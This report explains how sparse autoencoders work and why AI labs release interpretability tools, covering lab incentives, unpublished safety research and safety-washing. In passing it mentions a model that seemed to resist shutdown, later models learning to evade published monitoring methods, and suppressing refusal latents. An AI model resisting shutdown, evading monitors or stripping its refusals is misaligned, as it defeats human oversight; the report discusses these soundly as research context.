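# Why AI labs release interpretability tools, and how the releases steer outside research

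## Research artifacts, sparse autoencoders and the people who use them

Interpretability is research that explains a language model's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of it happens at labs, the companies that train frontier AI models. The labs discussed here are mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Besides papers, they release research artifacts that other people can use in their own research, such as model weights, trained components, code, datasets and interactive tools. The main example below is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

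In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic science on them as its two main goals. Later that year the team released more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. In the accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said they hoped the release would make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for the wider community. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in a post that the team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research, and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". Seven of the post's eight authors had also signed the Gemma Scope paper. They still planned to use SAEs as one tool among others.

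Judging whether lab releases have led a field in the wrong direction involves three questions that need different evidence. The first is why a lab releases an artifact, and the evidence for its motives is what it states, what it stands to gain and what it keeps back. The second is whether the release changes what outside researchers study. This causal question depends on what they would have studied without the release, which nobody can observe directly. This report calls such influence agenda-setting, whether or not the lab intended it. The third is whether the influence does any good, which is a judgement about how a field should spread its effort.

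Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A lab with generous motives can still draw too many researchers to one approach, and too many can also choose a method without anyone's encouragement because it looks like the best one available. The DeepMind post made a claim about where effort had gone, but not about who had directed it there.

### Kinds of research artifact

One can sort artifacts by the work they spare the person who picks them up.

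| Artifact | What the user no longer has to do | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | Work out the idea | Software, data, computing power and the skill to rebuild the method |
| Code | Write the software | Computing power for training, and a model to study |
| Dataset | Collect and clean the examples | A method, and the means to train it |
| Trained weights | Run the training | Hardware that can run the model, and some programming |
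| Hosted tool | Install or run anything | A web browser and a question that the site can answer |

The Gemma Scope team put the weights of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, under a permissive licence, and added a tutorial. It also open-sourced Mishax, a library it had used to fit its interpretability code to the newest Gemma models. People who did not want to program could use a demo on Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, to type a sentence and see which learned directions responded to it. Outside researchers release datasets too. For *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained their own SAEs on roughly 195,000 medical questions and answers, and published the data.

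All of these depend on an earlier release, the Gemma 2 weights. An SAE is specific to one place in one model, and it is of little use to someone who cannot run that model. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that several of the largest earlier SAE projects had used proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on them.

The more work an artifact saves its users, the more decisions its maker has already made for them. Researchers who download trained SAEs also accept the maker's choice of model, layers and training text. Gemma Scope included some SAEs for a chat version of Gemma 2. The team had trained these SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, without any real conversations. Smith and colleagues later suspected that this was a poor choice for chat-related tasks, and retrained the SAEs. A user with less computing power would have had to use them as released,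 or might never have noticed the possible problem.

### The researchers outside the labs

The field is small and young. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, said it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Here, an outside researcher is anyone in the field who doesn't work for a frontier lab. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, has contributors from a fair cross-section of the field. They include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as people from research organisations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI, universities including MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv, the start-up Goodfire, and MATS, a training programme that places newcomers with experienced mentors.

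Some of those mentors work at labs. For instance, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports a study that Subhash and Josh did in Nanda's MATS stream. A lab can therefore shape an outsider's choice of topic through supervision as well as through what it releases, which matters when judging how much of that choice to attribute to the releases.

Outside researchers lack computing power, access and engineers. Lieberum and colleagues said the high cost of training a full set of SAEs limited research outside industry. Anyone can send text to a closed commercial model and read the reply, but only the company can read the model's internal activations. Training also takes engineering work. To train even one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without waiting for data, the DeepMind team needed to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk. To feed many training runs at once, it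 built a system of shared servers that a doctoral student is unlikely to have.

These shortages limit some kinds of work much more than others. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to resist being shut down. His team read the model's written-out reasoning, then varied the prompts, and found that the model was confused about which instruction came first. He said the investigation didn't require a lab and that anyone could do the same with a good open model.

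### Activations and superposition

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. When the model processes a text, it combines the weights with the text layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Anyone who has the weights can inspect all of these numbers, but according to Nanda, nobody knows what they mean.

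Each number in the list is called a "neuron", and Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, another natural unit of the network. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If the model stores more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring one concept also picks up a little of the concepts that overlap with it. Shi and colleagues call this interference, and it stays tolerable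 as long as few concepts are present at once.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any mixture of amounts (r, g, b) gives a point in the plane. The three directions add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of every colour does not move the point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), and nobody who sees only the point can tell which colour went in.

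The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can be active at a time, in non-negative amounts. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and only one mixture of the two bordering colours produces each point in a wedge or on its edge. Salmon and white need all three colours, so they can no longer be represented. Recovering concepts from activations makes the same trade-off in thousands of dimensions instead of two, and it assumes a sparsity that nobody has been able to verify for a real model.

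### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text and collects the activations at one chosen place. Each activation x then passes through an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds an offset b_enc, and applies σ, a function that turns negative (and in some designs small positive) values into zero. The result f is a list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero, with M much larger than n. The decoder matrix W_dec has M columns, each of them a direction in the activation space. The decoder's output x̂, the reconstruction, is the sum of the directions whose entry in f is above zero, each scaled by that entry, plus a fixed offset b_dec. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the language model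 is supposed to contain. It is uncertain whether the latents and the features coincide.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets so as to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using many latents, S(f), weighted by λ. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the entries of f. As Shi and colleagues describe, training can reduce that penalty by shrinking every entry, even when the same latents stay active. Gemma Scope's SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead, and learn a threshold for each latent, below which its entry becomes zero. None of this training uses human labels.

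In the colour example, let the columns of W_dec be the three colour directions, let W_enc be its transpose, set the offsets to zero, and let σ replace negative numbers with zero. Pure red, x = (1, 0), gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. σ sets the two negative readings to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. Mixing red in the amount 1 with green in the amount 0.4 gives an activation of about (0.8, 0.35) and readings of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The overlap with red has pushed green's reading below zero, so σ removes green too. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.12.

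No other encoder of this form, with one latent per colour, would get every two-colour mixture right. The correct amount of red is x₁ + x₂/√3 on the green side of the red direction and x₁ − x₂/√3 on the blue side, and one linear map with a cut-off cannot equal both. A slower procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of each point would succeed here. In related theoretical work, Shi and colleagues report that a purely linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k active features, while sparse optimisation can do so with a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

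The same mixture shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Suppose the penalty is λ for each active latent. A description that uses red and green has no error, so its loss is 2λ. A description that uses red alone has a loss of 0.12 + λ, which is lower when λ exceeds 0.12, even though green went into the mixture. If λ is very small, an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly, but with so many latents active at once that no person could read the result.

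There is no single correct value of λ, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different settings at each place in the model and plotted the average number of active latents against fidelity. They measured fidelity mainly by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the language model's predictions became. Adding more latents to an SAE improves this curve, but a bigger dictionary does not necessarily hold more concepts, since a latent that covers a broad topic in a small SAE often splits into several narrow ones in a large SAE.

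### The missing ground truth

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. An SAE performs the decomposition. Somebody (often another language model) must then describe each latent by looking at the texts that activate it, and somebody must test the description. Ideally, the test would use a list of the concepts that the model really uses, but no such list exists. Smith and colleagues called this a main reason it was so unclear how well SAEs worked, and doubted whether such "true concepts" exist at all. The Gemma Scope paper had already listed whether SAEs find true concepts as an open problem, and had noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

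Researchers can test SAEs on artificial data, where they choose the true directions and generate the activations from them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. That figure applies to the data they generated, and a real model may store its concepts in a way that is easier or harder to recover. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on real models in which SAEs trained on the same model and data, but with different random starting values, learned substantially different sets of latents. If there is one correct list, at most one of those SAEs can have found all of it.

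How damaging this is depends on what researchers wanted from SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the March 2025 post, was content to regard them as a kind of fancy clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. He granted that many others had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents, and had reason to be disappointed.

### Linear probes, steering vectors and transcoders

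A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as requests with harmful intent, and fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the information can be easily read from the activations, but Shi and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses it.

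A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations as it runs, to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to take the average activation on texts that show a property and subtract the average on texts that do not.

Probes and steering vectors both require the researcher to name a property in advance and find examples of it. SAEs were attractive because they might turn up concepts nobody had thought to look for. But while almost anyone can make a probe or steering vector, Lieberum and colleagues described SAEs as potentially very expensive and difficult to train. A released probe would save an outside researcher an afternoon or so, whereas whether that researcher works with SAEs at all can depend on a lab releasing trained ones. Any effect of releases on the choice of method should therefore be easier to find with SAEs than with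 probes.

The transcoder is a relative of the SAE and has similar costs. An SAE reproduces the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes the input of one of the model's sublayers and predicts that sublayer's output. Both do this using a few active latents. Transcoders make it possible to trace computation through a model, because a latent's direct contribution to another in a later layer is its current strength multiplied by a fixed number calculated from the transcoders' weights. The trace describes the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate it correctly, and Shi and colleagues note that the calculation does not bound the transcoders' error.

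## Why a lab releases some tools and holds others back

Training a full set of SAEs or transcoders is expensive, and the people who download them pay nothing. A lab that gives them away either expects some other benefit or wants the research done for its own sake. Labs and their staff have mentioned several possible benefits: faster progress in a science the lab cares about, new recruits, outside work on the lab's own models and problems, and researchers who are happier because they can publish. A better reputation with the public and regulators may be another. A lab has to weigh these benefits against its engineers' time, the risk of helping competitors or criminals, and the chance that outsiders find something embarrassing.

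A research team and its employer can want different things from the same release. The team may propose it to advance the science, and a manager may approve it to help with hiring, so it is often a mistake to look for a single motive.

### Faster science

The reason labs give most openly for releasing tools is to speed up research. When Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope, they said they hoped to accelerate the community's work. Researchers had already used SAEs to learn a lot about small models. The team wanted them to apply the techniques to modern models, study more complex abilities such as step-by-step reasoning, and try the tools on practical problems like hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

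If one team trains SAEs once, a hundred outside researchers who need them can start directly on their own questions. The lab can then read whatever they publish. Competitors can read it too, which would worry a company that sold ordinary products. But a lab that wants to prevent accidents with powerful AI gains when competitors use the results, because an accident elsewhere could be just as bad. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They add that it is unclear how such values affect the choice of research topics, and that the companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

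Anthropic has also shared unfinished work. *Circuits Updates* (2024) is a collection of informal notes from April of that year. The interpretability team asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some of the notes covered minor points that the team was unlikely to turn into a paper. One gave nearly complete instructions for training an SAE, including the loss function, the starting values for the weights, a default of 200,000 training steps, batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations, and a sparsity penalty λ that rises from zero to about 5 over the first 5% of training. The team also reported how its SAEs performed on two tiny models. At one place in a four-layer model, the recommended λ gave about 33 active latents at a time and, by the team's measure, kept about 90% of the model's predictive performance. An outside group could train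 its own SAEs and check whether it got similar numbers.

The recipe works on any model, including a competitor's, so its release is better explained by a wish for general progress than by a wish to tie researchers to Anthropic's products. The release is not very strong evidence of generosity, though, because the team had already worked out the recipe for its own use and only had to write it down.

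### Hiring

In the same update, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, and that its own team held 17 of them. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. Hiring ten more from the remaining 33 or so would have meant taking almost a third of everyone else's staff, so most new recruits had to come from other fields or be just entering this one.

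Releasing tools helps a lab hire in two ways. A student who spends half a year working with a lab's SAEs learns the lab's own methods, and the lab doesn't pay for the training. The lab can also judge the student's ability from the resulting paper and code, probably better than from an interview. The lab's published papers attract applicants too, but don't give them much practice.

Anthropic clearly sees the readers of its research as possible recruits. Its April 2024 update opened with hiring plans, before the technical notes, and a later note about a new working group on more interpretable model designs ended with an invitation to apply. This is weaker evidence about why the team publishes, because a team that published purely for scientific reasons would also advertise its jobs where the people it wants to hire are reading.

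Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, was more direct in an email to Elon Musk, then one of its backers, on 2 January 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. According to the text on Internal Tech Emails, a site that republishes technology companies' correspondence, he added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the main part of this passage on its own website during its dispute with Musk, along with Musk's reply, "Yup". Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to make his motives look better than they were. But he was writing about all of OpenAI's research, years before the releases of SAEs. The email shows how one founder thought about openness, but it can't explain why a lab released any particular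 interpretability tool.

Delaney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They expect that most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, at least in the near future, so it should do little for a company's reputation with them. But technically skilled job candidates can recognise impressive interpretability work, which helps the company hire them.

It is harder to establish whether labs have hired people who used their tools. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of a 2023 paper on SAEs from outside the labs, and by April 2024 he had co-written, with four others, the section of Anthropic's update that reviewed other groups' work. A researcher could evidently move from SAE work outside the labs to a job at one within months. However, his paper came before the large releases of trained SAEs, so those releases can't explain his move. To show that releases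 bring in recruits, we would need to know how many of a lab's applicants had used its tools, and how many of those would have applied anyway.

### Outside work on the lab's own problems

Management researchers have studied why firms in other industries give away knowledge they could have kept secret. *Cui Bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) calls this selective revealing. A firm can reveal a problem it wants others to solve, as Intel and HP did when they published calls for research on difficulties they faced. It can also reveal a solution it wants others to adopt, as IBM did in 2005 by opening 500 patents to open-source programmers. *Cui Bono?* attributes IBM's decision to a desire to support collective work it could profit from, rather than to altruism.

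They argue that a firm can gain from revealing knowledge even if nobody who uses it ever contacts the firm. New knowledge builds on old knowledge, so people who start from the firm's ideas tend to produce later work that the firm can use. They call this "induced isomorphism", meaning that the firm gets others to produce knowledge more like its own. One of the four strategies they distinguish is agenda-shaping. They expect selective revealing to be most useful when a firm doesn't know who its best partners would be, when coordinating with them would be expensive, or when they would be unwilling to collaborate. At least the first two conditions apply to a lab facing hundreds of scattered students and academics.

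This theory is about firms in general and contains no measurements of AI labs. If it is right, a purely self-interested lab could have good reasons to release tools, but the theory doesn't show whether any lab acted on those reasons.

Labs have revealed both problems and solutions. In the April 2024 update, Anthropic described an open problem called attribution dictionary learning. Ordinary SAE training looks only at the activations and ignores what the language model goes on to do with them. The team proposed that latents should be sparse in their effects too. In the notation introduced earlier, and with L for the language model's own loss, the proposed training objective is:

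loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + α‖f ⊙ ∇_f L‖₁ + β|(x − x̂) · ∇_x L|

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. In the third, the gradient ∇_f L measures how quickly the model's loss would change as each latent grew stronger. Multiplying each latent's gradient by its current strength (⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication) estimates how much that latent matters to the model's output. Penalising the sum of these estimates pushes most of them towards zero. The last term penalises effects on the output that the SAE fails to capture.

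Anthropic's team had briefly tried this on a one-layer model and found the resulting features about as good as the usual ones, but it did not consider the test conclusive. It did not expect to return to the idea for a few months, and suggested that someone else might investigate it in the meantime. The suggestion took perhaps a page of writing, and if someone followed it and published, the team would get the result without doing the work itself.

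One of Lieberum and colleagues' stated aims for Gemma Scope was to make Google's Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research. An outsider who discovers how Gemma 2 stores some fact, or finds a way to detect its misbehavior, has done unpaid work on a Google model. The finding may also apply to Google's closed models, to the extent that the company builds them similarly.

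The choice of Gemma is weak evidence of the team's motives, because a team that cared only about science might well have made the same choice as one that cared only about promoting Gemma. Each SAE is made for one particular model, so any release would have favoured someone's model. The team could have used another company's open model, but it had already built software for its own.

Outside researchers have their own reasons to accept such offers. In *Choose Your Weapon*, a guide for academics who can no longer compete with companies on computing power, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) suggest analysing publicly available models instead of building new ones. Describing a model's mechanisms can help to create better models later, though they remark wryly that this will be done by "someone else, with resources". Universities struggle with large engineering projects, they explain, because a doctoral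 student needs several first-author papers within a few years, while a large project occupies a whole team for months or years and has only one first author. A set of trained SAEs suits such a student because one person can use it to answer a single question without a big training run.

Interpretability research suits universities too. Delaney and colleagues point out that academics can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models, and can readily publish the results. But according to Togelius and Yannakakis, relying on other people's trained models narrows the research one can do.

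### Researchers who want to publish

Some scientists enjoy discussing their work and getting recognition for discoveries. If they value this enough, a company that lets them publish can hire them for less, or hire better scientists for the same money. The economist Scott Stern tested this in a 2004 study of biologists. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes for an MIT course, sets out Stern's model and results.

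Suppose a company decides whether to let its researchers work somewhat like academics. SCI equals 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A scientist has ability γ. The freedom is worth αγ to the scientist, and it raises the value of the scientist's research to the company by βγ, for example because people who publish keep up with their field. The scientist can bargain for a share φ of that extra value. The salary is then:

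w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α) · SCI

where γβ₀ is the salary without the freedom. Publishing lowers the salary if α is larger than φβ, that is, if scientists value the freedom more than they can charge for the productivity it brings.

Suppose a scientist with ability γ = 1 values the freedom to publish at $30,000 a year (α), and that freedom makes the research worth $20,000 more to the company (β). If the scientist can bargain for half of that gain (φ = 1/2), the salary falls by $30,000 − $10,000 = $20,000. The company also gets $20,000 in better research, so it should allow publication as long as openness costs it less than $40,000. In general, it should do so when γ[α + (1 − φ)β] exceeds the fixed cost of openness. This amount grows with γ, so the companies that compete for the most able researchers have the most reason to let them publish.

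Stern tested for such a discount by comparing different job offers to the same person. Comparing salaries across companies wouldn't reveal it, because the best scientists get the highest pay and may also insist most on publishing, which makes freedom and high pay appear to go together. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral position at leading universities and medical centres, and collected 164 job offers from 66 people who had more than one. Across all the offers, jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant, but among offers to the same person, science-oriented employers paid about 20% less. The results were similar when he left out academic jobs.

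Williams points out that the discount need not reflect a love of science. A biologist might accept lower pay now because publications help in finding a better job later. The motive matters to the employer because someone who is building a portfolio may leave sooner than someone who publishes for pleasure.

Stern's result comes from sixty-six biologists more than twenty years ago, and salaries and competition for staff are very different at AI labs. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to carry over than its size. The result also concerns permission to publish, and a paper without a tool would satisfy much of that wish. Releasing a tool brings its makers additional citations, probably from every outsider who uses it.

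### What a release costs

Lieberum and colleagues used about 15% as much computing power to make Gemma Scope as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models it mainly covers. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Bigger models require much more computation because the encoder and decoder matrices each contain n × M numbers. Doubling both the width of the model's activations and the number of SAE latents roughly quadruples the computation needed for every activation.

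A lab would pay some of this cost anyway, since it trains SAEs for its own research. But the DeepMind team trained SAEs at every layer and sublayer of two models, probably more than any one of its own projects needed, so the release must account for a fair part of the cost.

Releasing a tool may also help competitors. Delaney and colleagues observe that safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more useful. Better interpretability could help companies design better models too, but the benefits are indirect, and nobody knows in advance what they will be.

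Releasing SAEs for a closed model would reveal the model's width, a detail that companies often keep secret for their best models. The decoder matrix has one row for every dimension of the model's activations, so anyone who downloaded it could count the rows. The latents might also give hints about the text the company used for training.

Misuse matters more for some kinds of safety research than for others. Robustness research, which tries to make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs, can show attackers which defences they have to beat. Delaney and colleagues regard interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish. It still carries some risk, because someone who can strengthen a latent can also suppress one, including one that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. With an open model, though, that person can already retrain the weights, so SAEs probably add little risk.

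Finally, outsiders who have a tool can test it, and may find that it works less well than its makers said or use it to find faults in the underlying model. Togelius and Yannakakis encourage academics to keep finding ways to break released models, regardless of what the sellers think, and a company can reasonably expect some of its users to do so.

### Small open models and large closed ones

All of these drawbacks are smallest when a company has already published the model's weights. SAEs for such a model reveal no secret design and give attackers little they didn't already have. Any faults outsiders find will usually be in a model that isn't the company's main product. The company can still gain recruits, publications and outside work.

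The labs' releases of SAEs fit this pattern. DeepMind released SAEs for Gemma 2 but not for Gemini, its commercial model. Anthropic trained SAEs on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and published its findings but did not release the SAEs. Delaney and colleagues describe the 2024 paper, in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for concepts such as deception, bias, power-seeking and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, also a commercial model, in the same year, but the trained SAEs it released were for GPT-2 small, a far older and weaker model.

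Even Anthropic's detailed training recipe was selective in this way. The team published full results for models with one and four layers, but said only that the method also worked on larger models of various sizes and with up to a few million latents.

A more innocent explanation is that outsiders can't run Claude or GPT-4 on their own machines, so SAEs for those models would have been little use to them. A lab with no secrets to protect might therefore have chosen the same small models. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether a lab lets outside researchers read or adjust a closed model's latents over the internet, without giving them any weights. Such access would remove the practical obstacle, so a lab that still refused to offer it would probably be worried about cost, competitors or scrutiny.

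### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 to see which safety topics the companies favoured. Each paper was relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the one category that fitted best.

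| Research topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | 1 | 1% |
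| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Elsewhere the study gives the number of interpretability papers as 17. The right figure for the final data must be 19, because the categories add up to 80 and interpretability comes to 24% only with that number. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of faulty code.

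The paper also assesses how much each topic would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback rates highly because it keeps chatbots from offending people and makes them more helpful, often quickly. Research on power-seeking rates poorly, since preventing a system from pursuing goals vigorously might make it less valuable. These judgements roughly match the number of papers on each topic, but the same people made the judgements and counted the papers, so the match is only weak evidence that incentives drove the research.

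Incentives explain interpretability research less well. It was the second most common topic, although the authors expected it to impress few customers and to improve products only indirectly. They suggest that Anthropic's particular values and history may be the reason, because Anthropic produced 12 of the papers. DeepMind and OpenAI together produced the other seven (or five, on the lower count) in 31 months. All three companies sell chatbots and compete for the same researchers, so shared incentives can't explain why Anthropic produced most of the papers.

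The study provides little evidence about tools because it counts only papers and leaves out research that companies shared in other forms. The period it covers also ends on 31 July 2024, the day DeepMind announced Gemma Scope.

### Safety research that stays inside

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies like DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish from around 2022, when they began turning their research into products. Communications staff could stop a paper if they thought it might frighten the public or help a competitor.

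In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a participant in the MATS training programme collected accounts from current and former employees. The author was confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves, and much less confident about why. The accounts differ from company to company:

- Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. A former policy researcher there described a growing number of hurdles, especially for papers that raised a problem without solving it. Another former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that its Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.
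- At DeepMind, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and had to convince several colleagues first. One former scientist complained that the company now cared more about products than about getting results out to the public.
- Two senior Anthropic researchers said that staff were largely free to publish. They also said that Anthropic doesn't publish everything, and that teams weigh the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it.

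These are a handful of anecdotes, several of them anonymous, and people at the same company disagree. In an online discussion after French-Owen's remark, one OpenAI employee said that the company does publish most of its research on extreme risks. The employee thought the unpublished work mostly concerned everyday problems, and that OpenAI simply rewarded people more for improving products than for writing papers. Another participant said they had met resistance to publishing on extreme risks there.

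Labs probably leave much of their safety research unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, many results are too small to justify the time, and some would help attackers. A reason specific to AI is that a published method for catching a misbehaving model can end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn to evade it. *On closed-door AI safety research* says benign reasons like these likely explain most unpublished safety work. A more worrying possibility is that companies hold back useful safety research to protect their image or their lead. The paper cites makers of self-driving cars, who are reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons.

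None of these accounts mentions labs hiding interpretability research in particular, as one would expect if publishing it has fewer downsides for a lab than publishing most other safety research. But if labs do publish more of their interpretability work, outsiders may overestimate its share of what labs work on. Suppose, for illustration, that the three companies had published all of their interpretability research between 2022 and 2024 and only half of everything else. Behind the 80 published papers there would then have been 19 pieces of interpretability work and 122 others. Interpretability would have made up about 13% of the companies' research, compared with 24% of their published papers.

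## Public standing, regulation and the charge of safety-washing

If labs publish interpretability research more readily than other safety work, the public may think the labs understand their models better than they do. Some critics suspect the companies want this, and call it safety-washing, which means presenting work so that a company looks safer or more careful than the work warrants.

### Two uses of the word

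Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in a July post of the same name on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss each other's work. A commenter there recalled hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl may have reinvented it. He modelled the term on greenwashing, which he illustrated with the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would misrepresent their AI projects in the same way.

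A company can safety-wash without anyone lying. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up really care about it. Interpretability research could be similar. The researchers may be sincere and their results real, but the company is still safety-washing if it presents those results as giving more protection than they do.

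Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, lists several tactics, including a focus on whichever approach to safety is convenient. Interpretability would be a convenient choice, because publishing it is less embarrassing for a company than publishing research on how dangerous its own models are. But the charge is hard to prove because researchers disagree about what makes AI safer, whereas anyone can check for greenwashing by comparing an oil company's advertisements with its emissions. Someone who expects little from interpretability may see any publicity for it as safety-washing.

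In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the same word for a problem they can measure. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the models' ranking matched their ranking by capabilities score, where 100% means the two rankings are identical and −100% means they are reversed.

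Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, had an 81% correlation with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety. About half of the benchmarks had this weakness. On some of the others, more capable models did worse. They were less able to resist prompts written to get around their rules (−31%) and more inclined to repeat a user's opinion back (−67%). The paper criticises Google DeepMind for citing part of a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on that part followed general ability closely (77%).

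These measurements can't settle the charge against interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks. They also worry about a different problem, work that makes models more capable being labeled "safety", whereas critics of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worry that research on them has hardly any practical effect. One cause that Ren and colleagues suggest, "safety by association", applies to both problems. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases is relevant to safety, and interpretability teams benefit from that assumption. The rest of this section uses "safety-washing" in Scholl's sense.

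### What a company's image could gain

Many people find it unsettling that companies sell machines they can't explain. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that a model is grown more than designed. He compared it to a horse, which you can train and ride without knowing why it suddenly stops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that finding out what models are thinking seems "of overriding importance". Interpretability research promises a remedy that people can grasp without mathematics. A journalist can describe a direction inside a model that represents deception much more easily than a new training objective.

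According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, policymakers and the public tend to assume that interpretability would be good, while experts argue about its value. If so, a company can gain credit with policymakers and the public for interpretability work before experts agree that the work deserves it.

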